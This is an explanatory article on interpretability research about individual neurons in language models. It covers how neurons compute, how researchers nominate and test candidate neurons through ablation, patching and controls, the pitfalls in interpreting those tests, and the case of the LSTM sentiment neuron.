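# Knowledge, skill, sentiment and concept neurons in transformer language models

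## What a neuron in a transformer is and what its label claims

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer contains tens of thousands to millions of small units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number for each piece of text the model processes. Over the past decade, researchers have reported neurons, alone or in small sets, whose numbers seem to stand for something a person can name, such as a fact about a city, the sentiment of a review or the French language. They name these neurons after what they seem to stand for, using terms like "knowledge neuron" and "sentiment neuron".

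Researchers disagree about how well such names fit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seem to rarely match one clean property of the input. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a short description usually captures what a neuron does when it activates strongly.

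### From tokens to logits

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of a running sum at that token's position, called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it.

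After the last block, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit is the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for that token, which means the model multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each one has a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the residual stream. A neuron is one unit of that hidden layer, and its activation is its value after the nonlinear function is applied and before the MLP projects back down to the residual stream.

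### One neuron written out

In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron has two vectors of the same length as the residual stream: its input weights *w* and its output vector *v*. Training fixes both. If *x* is the residual stream at some position, the neuron's activation there is

*a* = GELU(*w* · *x*)

and the neuron adds *a* × *v* to the stream. (This leaves out constant bias terms and a rescaling of *x* known as layer normalisation.) GELU(*z*) equals *z* times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Large positive inputs come through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero.

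For example, suppose the stream has three entries instead of thousands, *x* = (2, 1, 0), and a neuron in the last MLP layer has *w* = (1, 0, −1) and *v* = (0, 0.5, 1). Then *w* · *x* = 2, and GELU(2) is about 1.95, so the neuron adds (0, 0.98, 1.95) to the stream. If the vectors for the tokens "Paris" and "London" are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), the neuron raises the logit for "Paris" from 1 to 3.93 and leaves the logit for "London" at 2. With only these two tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of "Paris" rises from 27% to 87%.

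The sum is this simple only in the last layer. If a neuron is in an earlier layer, later layers also process the vector it added, and they may amplify, cancel or transform it.

Most recent models use a gated neuron, which has a third vector. Shazeer defined the common variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Nobody has a settled account of why gating helps; Shazeer put it down to "divine benevolence". A SwiGLU neuron has gate weights *g* as well as input weights *w*, and its activation is

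*a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*w* · *x*)

where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)), a curve much like GELU. The neuron again adds *a* × *v* to the stream. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which has GELU in place of Swish.

A GELU neuron's activation is either strongly positive or close to zero. A gated neuron's activation is a product, so it can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector. With *v* as above, *g* = (1, 0, −1) and *w* = (0, 1, 0), the input *x* = (2, 1, 0) gives an activation of about 1.76, which raises the logit of "Paris" by 2.64. The input *x* = (2, −1, 0) gives −1.76, which lowers the logit by 2.64. Swish also dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so when *g* · *x* and *w* · *x* are both −1, the activation is about 0.27.

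The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both *w* and *v* reverses the sign of every activation but doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. The important distinction is between the four possible combinations of signs at the gate and the linear input.

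*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector points towards the token "again". Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens and sorted the neuron's activations by the signs of its gate and linear input. In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the linear input negative, so the neuron was suppressing "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17.34% of cases both were negative, which made the activation positive. In the strongest of these, "again" was the correct next token or a plausible one, for instance after "once". The two combinations with a positive linear input showed no obvious pattern. A researcher who looked only at the largest positive activations, as was usual for older models, would have seen one of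 these last two groups and probably given up on the neuron.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Much of the work on named neurons starts from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted the MLP layer as a memory. The layer computes f(*x*Kᵀ)V, where the rows of K are the neurons' input weights, the rows of V are their output vectors and f is the nonlinearity. They observed that this is nearly the formula for a key-value memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a mix of the values attached to the keys that match. The only difference is that a key-value memory scales its matches to sum to one. On this reading, a neuron's input weights are a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next.

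To test the claim about keys, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer and 65,536 in all, and drew ten neurons at random from each layer. They computed the activation of each of these 160 neurons on every prefix of every sentence in the training set and kept the 25 prefixes that scored highest. They assigned each neuron to one graduate student in natural language processing, who looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes, described each pattern, and marked it as shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic).

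The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and one neuron in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more typical of layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to text about television shows. The average was 3.6 patterns per neuron, which counts against each neuron having one meaning, though some of the patterns overlap. For one neuron in layer 5, the annotator listed both "ends with the word 'press'" and a press and news topic. The 25 strongest prefixes also give no information about a neuron's weaker activations, which are far more numerous.

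The evidence for the claim about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's token vectors to find the highest-scoring token, then compared it with the token that followed the neuron's top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the tokens still differed for the great majority of upper-layer neurons.

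A single neuron rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time. A later paper by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, therefore treated the output of each MLP layer as an additive update to a distribution over the vocabulary. The memory reading describes the structure of an MLP layer well, and there is some evidence that keys respond to recognisable patterns, but this does not establish that any one neuron holds a fact.

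### Why look at single activations at all

One reason to study neurons individually is that the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In a layer with two neurons and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the pair (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. The axes of the hidden layer are therefore special, because rotating them changes the computation. The residual stream has no such special axes, at least in theory, since the matrices each layer uses to read from and write to it could absorb a rotation without changing the model's output.

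Elhage, Hume and colleagues call special axes a privileged basis. In their account, such a basis makes features (properties of the input that the network represents) more likely to line up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One hypothesis is that this results from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition as *m* features in *d* dimensions, with *m* much larger than *d*. The features then interfere with one another, which does little harm as long as few are active at once.

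Superposition is the main reason many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### Other things that papers call neurons

Many papers use "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the early work, applies the word to a single output dimension of any component. By its count, a layer of BERT base, a widely studied model from 2018, has 768 neurons and one attention head has 64. The survey notes that other authors call the same things features, experts or units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a similarly broad definition but concedes that it hides a difference, since neurons in different places often encode different types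 of features.

The difference between a hidden-state dimension and an MLP neuron matters when comparing results. Each of BERT's 768 hidden-state dimensions is a coordinate of the residual stream and holds part of what every earlier layer has added. Setting it to zero damages all those contributions, whereas setting one MLP neuron to zero removes one vector from one layer. The coordinate is also arbitrary in theory, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in the residual stream or in the keys, queries and values inside attention heads.

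In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual stream coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They suspect the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A hidden-state dimension can therefore stand out for reasons that have more to do with the optimiser than with language.

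SAE features are even further removed from neurons, because each is a direction that a separate network has learned. Switching one off therefore slightly changes many of the model's own activations. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared MLP neurons with the features of a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate an MLP layer. They found that most of the features had no similar neuron in the original layer. Counts of "neurons" can't be compared directly between studies either, since forty are 5% of a BERT hidden state but 0.06% of the MLP neurons in the model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied.

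### What "Paris neuron" can mean

The label "Paris neuron" could mean that text about Paris activates the neuron, or that the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "Paris". A neuron can do either without the other. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared input and output weights in 12 models and found that neurons in the early-middle layers often add more of the direction they respond to, while neurons in later layers tend to subtract it. A late-layer neuron that activates on Paris may well make the model less likely to produce "Paris".

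Beyond that, the name can imply five separate claims. The weakest is that the neuron is selective, meaning that its activation differs between text about Paris and other text. A stronger claim is that the neuron is predictive, meaning that one could tell from its activation alone whether a new passage is about Paris. A neuron that activates on 90% of passages about Paris and 1% of other passages is very selective. But if one passage in a thousand is about Paris, only about 8% of the passages that activate the neuron are about Paris, so its activation alone is weak evidence that a passage is about Paris.

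Most early methods could support only these two claims. Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods into five families:

- visualisation, in which a person looks at a neuron's activations on sample text
- corpus-based methods, which match activations against the presence of a concept across many texts
- probing, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from the activations and ranks neurons by the weights it gives them
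- causation-based methods, which tie neurons to the model's own predictions
- a miscellaneous group, including clustering and the generation of text that maximises an activation

Of these, only the causation-based family connects a neuron to what the model outputs. In probing, whether a concept seems to be represented by one neuron or many also depends partly on which penalty the experimenter applies to the classifier's weights. The common L1 penalty pushes the classifier to pick out very few neurons, while L2 spreads the weight over groups.

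The next two claims, that a neuron is necessary and that it is sufficient, are causal. Mueller and colleagues trace them to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that event B depends causally on event A if B would have happened with A and would not have happened without A. A Paris neuron is necessary if the model stops producing "Paris" when a researcher removes the neuron's activation, and sufficient if forcing the activation up makes the model produce "Paris". Other components sometimes make up for a missing one, as researchers have seen with attention heads, so a neuron may matter in normal use and still fail the test of necessity. Sufficiency can be too easy to show. In the last layer, any neuron whose output vector favours "Paris" over every other token will make the model produce "Paris" if a researcher forces its activation high enough, whatever text normally activates it.

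The fifth claim is that the neuron is specific, meaning that changing it doesn't affect the model's other behaviour. Setting a Paris neuron to zero might also make the model worse at producing "London", writing French or recalling capitals in general, and a researcher who measured only "Paris" would miss this.

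## How researchers test whether a neuron drives behaviour

Researchers usually pick a few candidate neurons first, then change the candidates' activations and measure what happens to the output. They narrow the field first because intervening takes a separate run of the model for every component, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution*. The model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied has 65,536 neurons, so testing each one on 100 prompts would take more than 6.5 million runs, and would still cover only one neuron at a time.

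### Nominating candidates

The simplest method is to read the text on which a neuron activates most strongly, as Geva and colleagues' annotators did. This is a good source of guesses, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), lists several problems with it. Readers tend to see concepts they already have. They can find a plausible theme for an arbitrary direction in activation space, so finding one doesn't prove that the neuron is a natural unit of the model. The theme may also depend on the choice of text. The review describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators gave the same directions in BERT very different meanings when the examples came from different datasets.

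Activation statistics use weak activations as well as strong ones. A researcher might subtract each neuron's average activation on English text from its average on French text and rank the neurons by the difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that such scores need no training but depend on the data. A neuron that is more active on the French sample may be responding to accented letters, or to a topic common in that sample.

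A researcher can also treat the neuron as a classifier by choosing an activation threshold and counting how often activations above it correctly identify French text. This measures how well the neuron alone distinguishes French from the other languages in the test. A neuron that separates French from English perfectly may fail when the test also includes Spanish.

Probes rank neurons by the weights a trained classifier gives them. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed an early supervised method for ranking individual neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied probing to pretrained transformers, using an elastic net penalty, which combines L1 and L2 so that the classifier can select both single neurons and groups. In that study, information about verbs was spread over many neurons, while a few neurons held most of the information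 about interjections.

All these methods relate a neuron to the model's input. Gradient times activation relates it to the output. The gradient is the rate at which some output *m*, such as the logit of the right answer, changes as the neuron's activation *a* changes. To estimate the effect of moving the activation from *a* to *a*′, researchers compute

score = (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

With *a*′ = 0 this is the activation times the gradient. One backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron, so the method takes little compute, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose an early neuron with activation *a* affects the output only through a later one that computes ReLU(*a* − 1). At *a* = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 1, so the score is 2, but zeroing the early neuron lowers the output by only 1. Variants that aim to reduce such errors include integrated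 gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between two inputs, and relevance patching, which changes the rules of the backward pass.

Arora and colleagues avoid the straight-line assumption by learning the ranking from interventions. They repeatedly replace the activations of all but the top-ranked components and adjust the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. Their method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding important parts of a model, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, these scores were for connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers rather than for neurons.

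Finally, researchers can identify which tokens a neuron's output vector promotes, as Geva and colleagues did. This needs no text, but it captures only the neuron's direct effect on the logits, which is a serious limitation in the middle of a model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring outputs was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. If a middle-layer neuron's output vector promotes "Paris", the next layer may remove part of that contribution before it reaches the logits.

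### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, asked whether the model uses it. They worked with two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, and used "neuron" for one of the 768 hidden-state dimensions rather than for an MLP unit. For grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender, they ranked the dimensions in three ways:

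- Linear uses the weights of a linear probe.
- Gaussian assumes that each dimension follows a bell curve, and adds dimensions one at a time according to how much they help its classifier.
- Probeless, their own method, trains nothing and ranks dimensions by the difference between their average values, for example on past-tense and present-tense words.

Antverg and Belinkov first found that a good classifier can score well even when its dimensions are poorly ranked. In some of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the Gaussian classifier did better with random dimensions, or even with those at the bottom of a ranking, than the Linear classifier did with the top dimensions from its own ranking. Part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage came from memorisation. When the researchers assigned random labels to words, it was also better at learning these, relative to its accuracy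 on the real task.

They then changed the top-ranked dimensions and looked at the word the model predicted. A change succeeded if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". Setting dimensions to zero rarely worked. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions without affecting the error rate, and when errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words like "and" or stray punctuation. Shifting the dimensions towards their average for the other value worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions that Probeless ranked highest gave the same word in the other gender in 37% of cases, compared with 0% for zeroing them.

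The Gaussian method generally gave the most accurate probes, but it usually did worst in these interventions on M-BERT, and Probeless usually did best. The three rankings still shared more of their top 100 dimensions than chance would predict, so the information that probes can read overlaps with the information the model uses. However, the experiment moved the top-ranked dimension by eight times the difference between the two averages, which may be further than it ever moves on real text. The result is therefore better evidence that these dimensions can control gender than that the model normally relies on them to do so.

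### Interventions and controls

There are five common ways to change a neuron's activation:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over other inputs.
- Resampling sets it to the value it takes on another input, chosen at random.
- Patching sets it to the value it takes on an input chosen on purpose.
- Amplification multiplies it, or sets it to a high value.

Mueller and colleagues treat such changes as one operation with different replacement values. The effect of each change is the difference in some output between the normal run and the changed run. The first three changes remove information to test whether a neuron is necessary. Amplification tests whether it is sufficient, and patching can test either, depending on which run the activations are copied from. Copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" shows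 which neurons can move the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". As Sharkey and colleagues point out, it can't show which neurons carry what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Two controls help researchers interpret the result. A random-neuron control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, usually from the same layers, to show whether the neurons under study matter more than others. A content-matched control replaces the studied neurons' activations with those from similar inputs, such as questions about other capitals, to show whether the neurons carry information about this particular input.

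### A worked example

Suppose a researcher is looking for a Paris neuron. One candidate's activation is near 2.5 on every question about a capital city, varying by about 0.1. Each unit of activation adds 0.4 logits to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. When the model is asked for the capital of France, "Paris" leads "London" by 2 logits, which gives "Paris" a probability of 88.1% if these are the only options.

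Zeroing the neuron lowers the lead by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 logit, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 73.1%. If zeroing random neurons has almost no effect, this looks like strong evidence that the neuron drives the answer. Resampling the neuron's activation from a question about another capital might only change it from 2.5 to 2.4. The lead then falls by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 logits, and the probability of "Paris" is still 87.7%.

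Both calculations multiply the same 0.4 by the size of the change. The neuron looks important when zeroed because zeroing moves its activation 25 times as far as switching between capitals does. Zeroing removes a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, perhaps one indicating that the question asks for a city. The neuron's small variations between capitals contribute only 0.04 logits, so it matters for questions about capitals but isn't a Paris neuron. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found a real group of neurons that behaved this way.

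The result of mean ablation depends on which texts are used to compute the neuron's average activation. An average over capital-city questions would be about 2.5, so almost nothing would change. If the neuron averages 0.2 on ordinary text, substituting that value would lower the lead by 0.92 logits. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often do not state such choices, although the replacement value, the reference texts and the measure of success can all change the outcome.

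Zeroing can also understate a neuron's importance. A second neuron might have an activation of 0.1 on the question about France and 5.6 on the same question about Britain, and lower the lead of "Paris" over "London" by 0.4 logits per unit. Zeroing it on the question about France changes the lead by 0.04 logits. Patching in its value from the question about Britain lowers the lead by 5.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 logits, and the model answers "London". *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) sets out the general rule for a simplified linear case. The effect of ablating a component depends on its level, while the effect of patching it depends on the difference between its levels on two inputs. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some cases patching any one of several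 components flips the answer, but ablating any one of them doesn't.

### How much a random-neuron control proves

Comparing neurons with randomly chosen ones is a weak test, because most neurons do very little. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that switching off 1,000 random units in the projection that computes the linear input *w* · *x* made the tested models only moderately worse at predicting text.

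A few random sets do a lot of damage, though, because they happen to include neurons the model needs. Comparing against only one or two random sets can therefore mislead in either direction. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared each of 16 neuron sets, chosen for different constructs, with 320 random sets. In the fully trained model, only eight of the 16 chosen sets did more damage than every random set. The chosen sets may still matter more on average, but a study with a single random set could not have separated those eight from the others.

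Researchers often pick neurons with large activations, so zeroing them removes more from the residual stream than zeroing the same number of random neurons, which complicates the comparison. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) corrects for this for SAE features by adding random features to the control until it removes a vector about as long as the one removed in the main test. The same correction would work for neurons.

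### Activations the model never produces

In the worked example, the neuron is never close to zero on a question about a capital. Zeroing it therefore gives later layers a combination of inputs they did not receive in training, and some of the effect may come from this unfamiliar combination rather than the loss of information.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one such side effect. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a component tends to shrink the stream, so the division scales everything else up. Rushing and Nanda examined an attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped the most. Zero ablation scaled up the rest of the stream on all these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampling on 90.66%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised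 the logit of the correct token, even though that head had been contributing to it.

Resampling and patching use values that the neuron takes on real text, but they can still create combinations of values that never occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this problem across a wide range of methods. It can be harmless, or it can push the model into behaviour unrelated to its normal mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed patching can change an answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. Amplification carries the greatest risk because researchers can choose a value far above any the neuron naturally takes.

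### Later layers that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when one layer is disrupted. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the top token's logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because later layers would also lose an input they rely on. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logits.

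Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. They found this self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to rescaling of the residual stream.

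Another part came from small sets of MLP neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This can happen without any part of the model detecting damage. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt.

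In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of the intervention and found that a later unit's response followed a straight line, *E*(λ) = own + γλ. The slope γ is fixed and applies with or without ablation, so on this account what looks like repair is a counterweight that also operates in normal runs. The line fitted 68 of the 81 downstream directions, some of them MLP neurons, that they examined in four models. They tested only one task, judging factual statements, but Patrawala and colleagues' finding that layers partly reverse one another in normal runs also suggests that counterweights are common.

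Under either explanation, a weak effect of ablation is poor evidence that a neuron is unimportant. One remedy is to remove more than one component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main circuit for a task, then looks for components that have become important in its absence. Most measurements of self-repair come from removing heads or whole layers, so they don't indicate how much compensation to expect after removing one neuron.

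### Small effects and reused prompts

Zeroing the neuron in the worked example lowered the probability of "Paris" from 88% to 73%. The model would still answer "Paris", so it would be wrong to report that the neuron determines the answer. Percentage changes in probability can exaggerate a neuron's effect even more. A token that goes from 0.01% to 0.1% becomes ten times as likely, but the model will still almost never produce it.

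Counting changed answers can also mislead, because the count depends on how far ahead the original answer was. If "Paris" had led "London" by only 0.03 logits, the trivial change from resampling would have changed the answer to "London". A study needs to report both the change in logits and the number of answers that changed.

Researchers also overestimate effects when they choose and test neurons on the same prompts. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons with no effect on average, but their measured effects on a small set of prompts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 logits. By chance alone, the ten largest effects will average about 0.17 logits. If the effects add up, removing all ten neurons will lower the logit by about 1.7 on those prompts but won't change the average logit on new ones. A random-neuron control won't reveal the problem, because the random neurons weren't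 chosen for their measured effects.

### Two rankings of the same units

In October 2026, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues compared a causal ranking of neurons with a correlational one in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* They gave five Qwen and Gemma models a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They identified one to nine attention heads in each model that mattered for the task, then ranked the individual dimensions of those heads' outputs. They call these dimensions neurons, although these are not MLP neurons.

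For the causal ranking, the researchers set each dimension to zero and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. For the other ranking, they sorted each dimension's activations into eight bins and calculated the information gain, which is how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt is a network question or an ordinary one. The two rankings had the same top dimension in only one of the five models. In three models, the top dimensions were different but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads.

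Kadir and colleagues also used the top dimension of the causal ranking to detect network questions. Its score was the probability that it rated a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. On held-out examples from the original source, it scored 0.969 or higher in four models but 0.665 in Qwen3-8B, about the same as a random dimension. On records from an independent source, its scores ranged from 0.285 to 0.866, with three of the five below 0.5. Detectors that used whole heads scored at least 0.971 on the same data.

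Before the researchers filtered the heads for specificity, their detectors were almost perfect on held-out examples but wrongly flagged every question that asked for a website's IP address when the prompt contained no record. Filtering fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

The study gives good reason not to treat the two kinds of ranking as interchangeable, but it may overstate the problem for MLP neurons. The dimensions of an attention head's output are not a privileged basis, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to carry a signal alone than to expect this of a single MLP neuron. The results also come from a single run per model.

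### A checklist for named neurons

The following questions apply to any claim that a neuron, or a set of neurons, drives a behaviour:

1. Is the "neuron" an MLP unit or something else, and what share of all such units does the set make up?
2. Did the researchers nominate it from its activations, its output vector, its gradient or an intervention?
3. Did they test it on prompts they had not used to choose it, and on data from another source?
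4. What value did they put in place of the normal activation, and does the neuron take such values on real text?
5. Did it have more effect than many random sets of the same number of neurons, with similar activations?
6. Did the effect remain when the replacement values came from closely similar inputs?
7. Did the model's answer change, or only its logits and probabilities, and by how much?
8. Did patching or amplifying the neuron produce the behaviour, as well as removing it end the behaviour?
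9. If removal did little, did the researchers check whether other components had compensated?
10. What other behaviour did they measure, and did it stay the same?

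## Sentiment neurons

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported one of the best-known named neurons, a single unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. The model, which was not a transformer, was trained only to predict the next character of such reviews.

### A single unit in a recurrent network

The model was a multiplicative LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. It read text one byte at a time, mostly one character in English, and predicted the next byte. It stored information about the earlier text in a state of 4,096 units. Unlike a transformer neuron, an LSTM unit carries its value from one byte to the next and adjusts it as new text arrives. Training took a month on 82 million Amazon reviews and used no sentiment labels.

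To find out what the state contained, the researchers ran the model over labelled reviews, recorded the final value of every unit, and trained a logistic regression classifier on these values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system. It was trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, one of which was highly predictive by itself.

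Radford and colleagues tested this unit on full-length IMDB film reviews. The distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A simple threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units was only slightly more accurate, at 92.88%. They took this to mean that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model had kept.

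The unit's value changed sharply at emotive words such as "best" and "horrendous", and it also changed at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a sentence complaining that something "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the sentence's end.

The 2018 version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* reports a second model that differed from the first only in how its weights were parameterised. Its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, so the first unit was probably not an accident of one training run. The paper suggests that the LSTM's gates, which multiply units one at a time, might encourage concepts to align with single units. The training data probably also mattered, because sentiment is very useful for predicting the text of a review. The model did less well on Yelp reviews of businesses, where a classifier that counted short phrases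 slightly outperformed it.

Finally, the researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. At 1 it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, which may be because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews in the training data by more than five to one. The paper shows five random samples for each setting, but it doesn't report how many reviews had the intended sentiment or compare the unit with any other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the unit can influence sentiment, but it doesn't measure how reliably.

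### Deleting the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, returned to the original model and asked how much a classifier loses without the sentiment unit. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on the sentiment unit alone, and one on all the others. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| Test set | All units | Sentiment unit alone | All other units |
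|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

Deleting the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, and it raised accuracy slightly on the Treebank. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random set of 100 units, and most did better on the Treebank than the sentiment unit alone.

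A classifier can do without a highly predictive unit if other units carry the same information in a weaker form. Suppose one unit's value averages 1.4 standard deviations above its midpoint on positive reviews and 1.4 below it on negative ones. A threshold on this unit is right 91.9% of the time. If 100 other units each shift by only 0.14 standard deviations, any one of them is right just 55.6% of the time, but if their noise is independent, their sum is also right 91.9% of the time.

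In this example, using both would raise accuracy to 97.6%, because the two sources make different mistakes. In the real model, adding all the other units to the sentiment unit raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 3.2 points. The sentiment unit and the other units therefore seem to make mostly the same mistakes, as one would expect if they hold copies of the same estimate.

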